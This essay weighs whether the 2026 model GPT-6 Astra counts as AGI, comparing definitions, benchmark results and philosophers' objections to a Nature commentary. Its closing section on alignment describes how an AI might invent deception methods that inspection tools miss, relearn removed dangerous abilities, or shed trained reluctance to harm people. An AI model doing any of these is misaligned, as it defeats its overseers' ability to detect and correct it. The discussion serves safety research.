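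The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, replied to Huang within hours. He said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*) and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Fortune, 2026). The AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras, in *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, called OpenAI's statements a marketing strategy to attract investors. Such motives are a reason to examine the claims carefully, but they do not show that the claims are false. The lack of a definition is a more serious fault, because nobody can check a claim of AGI without one.

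### Comparison with earlier tests

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. These tests include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain, and the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. None of them is generally accepted as a test of AGI.

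Astra's scores on modern benchmarks vary widely. It reached 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests have no common scale of difficulty, so these scores do not prove that Astra is worse at automation than at mathematics. Most people would score close to zero on that tier of FrontierMath. Comparing Astra's breadth with a person's would require human results on every test.

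The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the results of several. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised it, putting it into a form that a computer can check. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's models can do, but not that Astra could have found it.

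The same confusion can arise between one version of a model and the next. For the imitation game, the AGI Society's table lists evidence from earlier GPT models and marks it as such. If AGI can be a group of systems, as Drexler and Tomašev et al. allow, the results from both OpenAI models could count. But the claim would then be about the group, and someone would have to test whether its members can work together on whatever task comes up.

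### From one success to general ability

Marcus had made a related objection in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, written before the model's release, when OpenAI announced its first mathematical results. He accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, inferring that a whole has some property because a part does. A system that solves certain hard mathematical problems may still be poor at other kinds of thinking, just as a gifted mathematician may write badly.

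Marcus also argued that mathematics might be a special case, because a program can check a proof and developers can generate any number of problems with answers they know to be correct. Neither is possible for a military strategy. This is a good reason not to generalize from mathematics to everything else. The argument applies less to ARC-AGI-3, where Astra also did very well, although games too have definite rules and outcomes.

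One example in Marcus's article soon became outdated. The computer scientist Ernie Davis wrote there that formalising human mathematicians' work did not seem close to being solved. In September Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, although that proof came from another AI model. The fallacy of composition is still an error in reasoning, but lists of things AI cannot do need frequent checking.

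Marcus prefers a broader test. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten very different tasks, and counted success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post that *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. If most people would fail them too, a machine's failure does not show that it is less general than a person.

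Forrester reached the opposite verdict using criteria it had published in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Its analysts concluded that Astra was AGI because it wrote its own software tools during ARC-AGI-3 games, but "barely competent" because it lost what it had learned when each run ended. Publishing the criteria in advance was good practice, but they are lenient. Forrester's lowest stage of AGI requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to reconcile with a definition that mentions several domains.

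### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields are philosophy, computer science and linguistics, made a more careful case in *Nature* in early 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their commentary, and its readers quote further passages. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
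2. No exact threshold exists, but there are clear cases. Humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines in the same way.
5. Language models now provide stronger evidence of this kind than we require of any individual person.
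6. Therefore some AI systems already have general intelligence.

The four researchers also answer several objections. One is that intelligence requires a body. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They compare a model that never acts unprompted to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Some critics say that language models need far more examples than children do. The researchers reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed one.

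The chess reply works only if intelligence consists in what a system can do, as environment-centred definitions hold. Chollet denies this. He would say that the faster learner of the two masters is more intelligent, even though they have the same skill at chess.

### Objections to the *Nature* argument

Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Tim Maudlin attacked steps 3 and 4. He began with the lookup table, as Block had, and then explained why the same behaviour can be good evidence in a person and poor evidence in a machine. Shoppers can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Engineers likewise built language models to produce human-sounding text, whereas we know that other people have brains like ours.

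Maudlin is right that background knowledge should affect how we interpret behaviour. It justifies demanding more from a machine, such as success on problems nobody could have prepared it for, but not disregarding its behaviour. Maudlin also claims that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

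Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the four researchers' argument. They define general intelligence by human tasks, but when critics mention tasks that involve movement, they call the demand for a body "an anthropocentric bias". An alien that could only send radio messages might be intelligent and still fail their definition. They could answer that controlling a body is not a cognitive task. Whether AGI has arrived would then depend on which tasks count as cognitive, and psychologists might well include planning a movement or judging a distance by eye.

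Will Conner suggested a stricter requirement, that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. The Oracle comparison does not refute this view, because anyone who holds it would deny that the Oracle is generally intelligent. The two sides define general intelligence differently, so more evidence about language models would not resolve their disagreement.

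### How good the system has to be

Some disagreements about AGI concern the level of ability more than its range. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats the two as separate. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks.

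The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn much better from much less reading. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it only did faster what he could already do himself. That is a demanding comparison, because few people could do everything a leading AI researcher can.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd applied four definitions of AGI to the models of early 2026 and concluded that the models met none of them. Todd judged them worse than almost all humans at projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom, and at dealing with people trying to cheat them. Some of these judgements may already be out of date, but Todd's reason for setting the standard at human level is more durable. A system with large gaps in its abilities remains a tool that people use, while one that can do nearly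 everything people do could replace them at work and take over AI research.

Even a test of real work needs a rule for turning marks into a verdict. Suppose a company gives an AI system ten tasks from its employees' work and marks each out of 100, with 90 as the standard it expects of employees. If the system scores 80 on every task, its average looks high, but it misses the standard on all of them. Most educated adults might also fail all ten, because the company's employees are specialists. The result would therefore be better evidence of whether the system can replace experts than of whether it can match an ordinary person.

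### Five definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

The table applies five definitions to GPT-6 Astra. It uses only that model's benchmark results, including those on ARC-AGI-3.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can (*Nature*) | Probably yes | Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning state preserved, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Results on everyday projects that last for weeks |
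| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, well short of full marks | Human scores on the same tests, and results from a wide range of occupations |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Undecided | Its benchmark scores do not cover all ten domains | A score for each domain, especially long-term memory storage |
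| Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Learned the games, but they are short and have fixed goals | Learning in long, open-ended work, and how much relevant training it had |
| Adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | Yes, to some degree | Worked out the rules of games as it played | Whether it keeps adapting over months of use |

GPT-6 Astra does well on both the environment-centred definition in the *Nature* commentary and Wang's agent-centred definition. It is much less clear whether the system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is also environment-centred. The results differ mainly because some definitions require more than others. The *Nature* definition, as its proponents apply it, requires the breadth of an ordinary person, and Wang's sets no minimum level of success. The charter requires a system to outperform people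 at work that many of them have trained for.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to obtain, since anyone with access to the model could run the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. Measuring how efficiently the model learns would be much harder, because that also depends on what was in its training data.

### The argument for a threshold

All five verdicts could change gradually as models improve. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that the underlying ability does not change gradually. On this view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and its capabilities rise sharply once it does. Ruthenis also attributes the view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The argument has six main steps:

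1. Some abilities are all-or-nothing. For example, a type of computer can either carry out every possible computation, given enough memory and time, or it cannot.
2. The world is far larger than any mind in it, so an agent has to simplify it with abstractions, as people do when they think of a mass of traders as a market.
3. Each new abstraction may follow unfamiliar rules. Markets do not behave like molecules. An agent that can cope with the world must therefore be able to model anything.
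4. People can do this, and only their memory and speed limit them.
5. A system either has this ability or lacks it.
6. A system that has it can invent concepts, plan with them and build further concepts on top, without waiting for more training. Its capabilities therefore rise sharply.

Ruthenis allows for some delay before the rise. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. In an AI system, the general ability might at first have little computing power and rarely override the specialised habits around it. But if it appeared in a model that already had enormous resources, the delay could be a few steps of a single training run.

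The argument goes too far at step 3. An agent that often meets unfamiliar things needs to be able to model many of them, but not everything. Step 4 is hard to test. Ruthenis argues that if people lacked a general ability, we should sometimes see an octopus succeed by methods we could never understand. The fact that we don't see this is some evidence that people can model any animal's behaviour, but it does not show that they can model everything, because we might not notice what we cannot conceive.

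### Whether language models have crossed it

Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 probably lacked general intelligence. A model can solve an equation that uses a made-up word as a variable because it already has a procedure with a place for a variable's name. Ruthenis suggested that models do everything this way, by filling in a vast collection of procedures learned in training, and that they cannot create new ones. Part of the evidence was that they had made no scientific breakthroughs.

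That evidence no longer holds, since AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Newer models may have crossed the threshold, or they may have solved these problems without crossing it. In the second case, general intelligence is less important than Ruthenis supposed when arguing that a system without it would be of little use for original science.

A sharp rise in test scores, such as the rise in the best ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026, would not show which response is right. Steady improvement in a basic skill can also produce a sudden rise if, for example, a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it.

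| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A better test would compare what a model can discover with what it already knew. Ruthenis considers training a model only on knowledge from before some date and asking it to make later discoveries. If the gap is a few years, the model might succeed just by combining known ideas from distant fields. If the gap is eighty years, most people would fail too, although Ruthenis counts nearly all of them as generally intelligent. A critic proposed removing a whole field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data and giving the model the problems that led people to invent it. Success would be strong evidence that the model can create concepts, but the developers would have to remove every trace of the field.

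### What universal computation implies

The comparison with computers in step 1 may count against a dramatic threshold. Even very simple systems can be capable of universal computation, such as Rule 110, a rule for switching a row of cells on and off, or a computer with a single type of instruction. Once a machine is universal, extra memory and better programs make a great practical difference, but they do not enlarge the set of things it could compute with unlimited memory and time. If general intelligence is similar, quite weak systems may already have it, and most of the important progress may come afterwards.

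Engineers built universal computers decades ago and combined them with many planning methods, but general intelligence did not suddenly arrive. Ruthenis replies that universal computation is only a prerequisite, and that a system also needs an algorithm that can plan with any model it constructs. On this account, general intelligence is all-or-nothing because universal computation is all-or-nothing.

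This does not follow. A lamp needs electricity to shine and is either connected or not, but a dimmer can still give it any level of brightness. A planning algorithm could likewise accept every kind of model and be good at using only a few of them. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran objected more broadly that much of the discussion about general intelligence conflates human intelligence with Turing's concept of universal computation. A universal machine can imitate any other machine but may be much slower, and speed is part of what we normally mean by intelligence.

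### Generality in degrees

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that generality "admits of degrees". Deep Blue could play only chess. The algorithms behind AlphaGo were more general because they could learn chess and Atari games as well as Go, but they could not go out and buy milk. The supplement adds that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

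A difference of kind can still exist within such a scale. In the supplement's example, Alice learns her way around a new town by memorising each route, while Beth studies a map. Alice may drive faster to the shops she knows, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited. Switching from memorised routes to a map is a change of method, and it could bring rapid improvement. But Beth's map may cover three streets or the whole town, so even this change can be gradual.

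*general intelligence is not that definite* argues more directly that general intelligence is not a yes-or-no property. Human thinking consists of many tools that people have accumulated and are still adding to, including words, mathematical concepts and the scientific method. Any threshold in this history would be arbitrary. The ability to invent such tools does not provide a clear threshold either, because it also grows. Mathematicians do not switch to a completely different way of thinking when they move from solving ordinary problems to inventing a concept.

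Steady growth can nevertheless produce a real threshold if improvements feed on one another. Suppose an AI system makes an improvement of size 1, which enables another of size $r$, then another of size $r^2$, and so on. As long as $r$ is below 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \ldots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The total is 2 when $r$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If $r$ reaches 1, the total has no limit. A smooth rise in $r$ can therefore have sudden consequences, even if the system acquires no new faculty. In practice $r$ would probably change as easy improvements ran out or better tools made new ones possible. A critic of Ruthenis accepts that an AI able to build on its own concepts would create such a feedback loop, but doubts that the loop would be stronger than existing ones, such as the use of AI to speed up AI research.

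### Armstrong's doubts

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong accepts that general intelligence is possible but suggests that it might be much harder to build than specialised intelligence, and less effective for the same effort. He illustrates this by scoring systems from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability. A system's power is the product of its three scores, so a very low score on any one of them greatly reduces its power.

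| System | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Two specialists combined | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |

If the first three systems take equal effort to build, developers should choose the specialist. The last row is based on the assumption that specialists are hard to connect, so combining one with scores of (100, 5, 5) and another with (5, 100, 5) produces a system weaker than either. Armstrong concludes that the most dangerous AI might have very little general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

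The result depends on the assumption about effort. If every point took the same effort, the effort needed for 30 points could produce either the generalist, with a power of 1,000, or a specialist with scores of (20, 5, 5) and a power of 500. Armstrong offers the numbers as a possibility, not an estimate. One reader replied that people have specialised in thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialist. This suggests that building a general learner and letting it specialise can work very well.

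Developments in AI since then favour that reader's view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists top scores in mathematics, unfamiliar games and cybersecurity for a single model. Specialised systems still play better chess, but general systems are no longer "pitifully inadequate", as Armstrong feared they might be. This makes general systems a more likely source of danger than they seemed in 2014, though it does not show that they became general all at once.

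### Whether safety methods carry over

The dispute matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Developers can test their methods only on existing systems. If general intelligence is a matter of degree, a method that works on one model has a reasonable chance of working on a slightly stronger one, and developers can correct mistakes as they go. If there is a threshold, as Ruthenis argues, methods that worked on every earlier system could all fail soon after a system crosses it.

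Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect this. A tool that looks inside a model for its usual methods of deception would miss new methods that the model invented later. Removing a dangerous ability would not help for long if the model could work it out again. Ruthenis compares removing an AI's skill at plotting while keeping its skill at engineering to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that could reflect on its own reactions might also discard trained habits, such as a reluctance to harm people, much as people sometimes overcome a phobia by deliberately exposing themselves to what they fear.

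Critics answer that the threshold might lie well below human ability. Developers could then study a weak general system safely and increase its resources slowly. Ruthenis thinks this could work in principle but expects two difficulties. Developers might not recognise such a system, because it would behave like a very good specialised one. And since its general ability would control little of what it did, they would learn about its older habits from most experiments. Ruthenis therefore wants tools that could detect the general ability inside the model. But nobody can build a reliable detector without knowing what to look for, and Ruthenis does not specify the algorithm in this argument.

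Even if there is no threshold, safety methods may stop working as systems become more capable. *general intelligence is not that definite* denies that there is a single line to cross, but it also argues that a system capable of impressive new mathematics would have to keep inventing better ways to think. Understanding its original design would not be enough for engineers to understand what it had become. Safety methods might then fail several times, at points that nobody could predict from a definition of AGI.

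Developers can look for such failures by checking whether a method that worked on one generation of models still works, without adjustment, on the next. A long run of successes would only weakly support the gradual view, because Ruthenis's theory also predicts success until the threshold. A failure would be more informative, even in a model that nobody calls AGI, because it would show that the method depends on something that changes as models improve.
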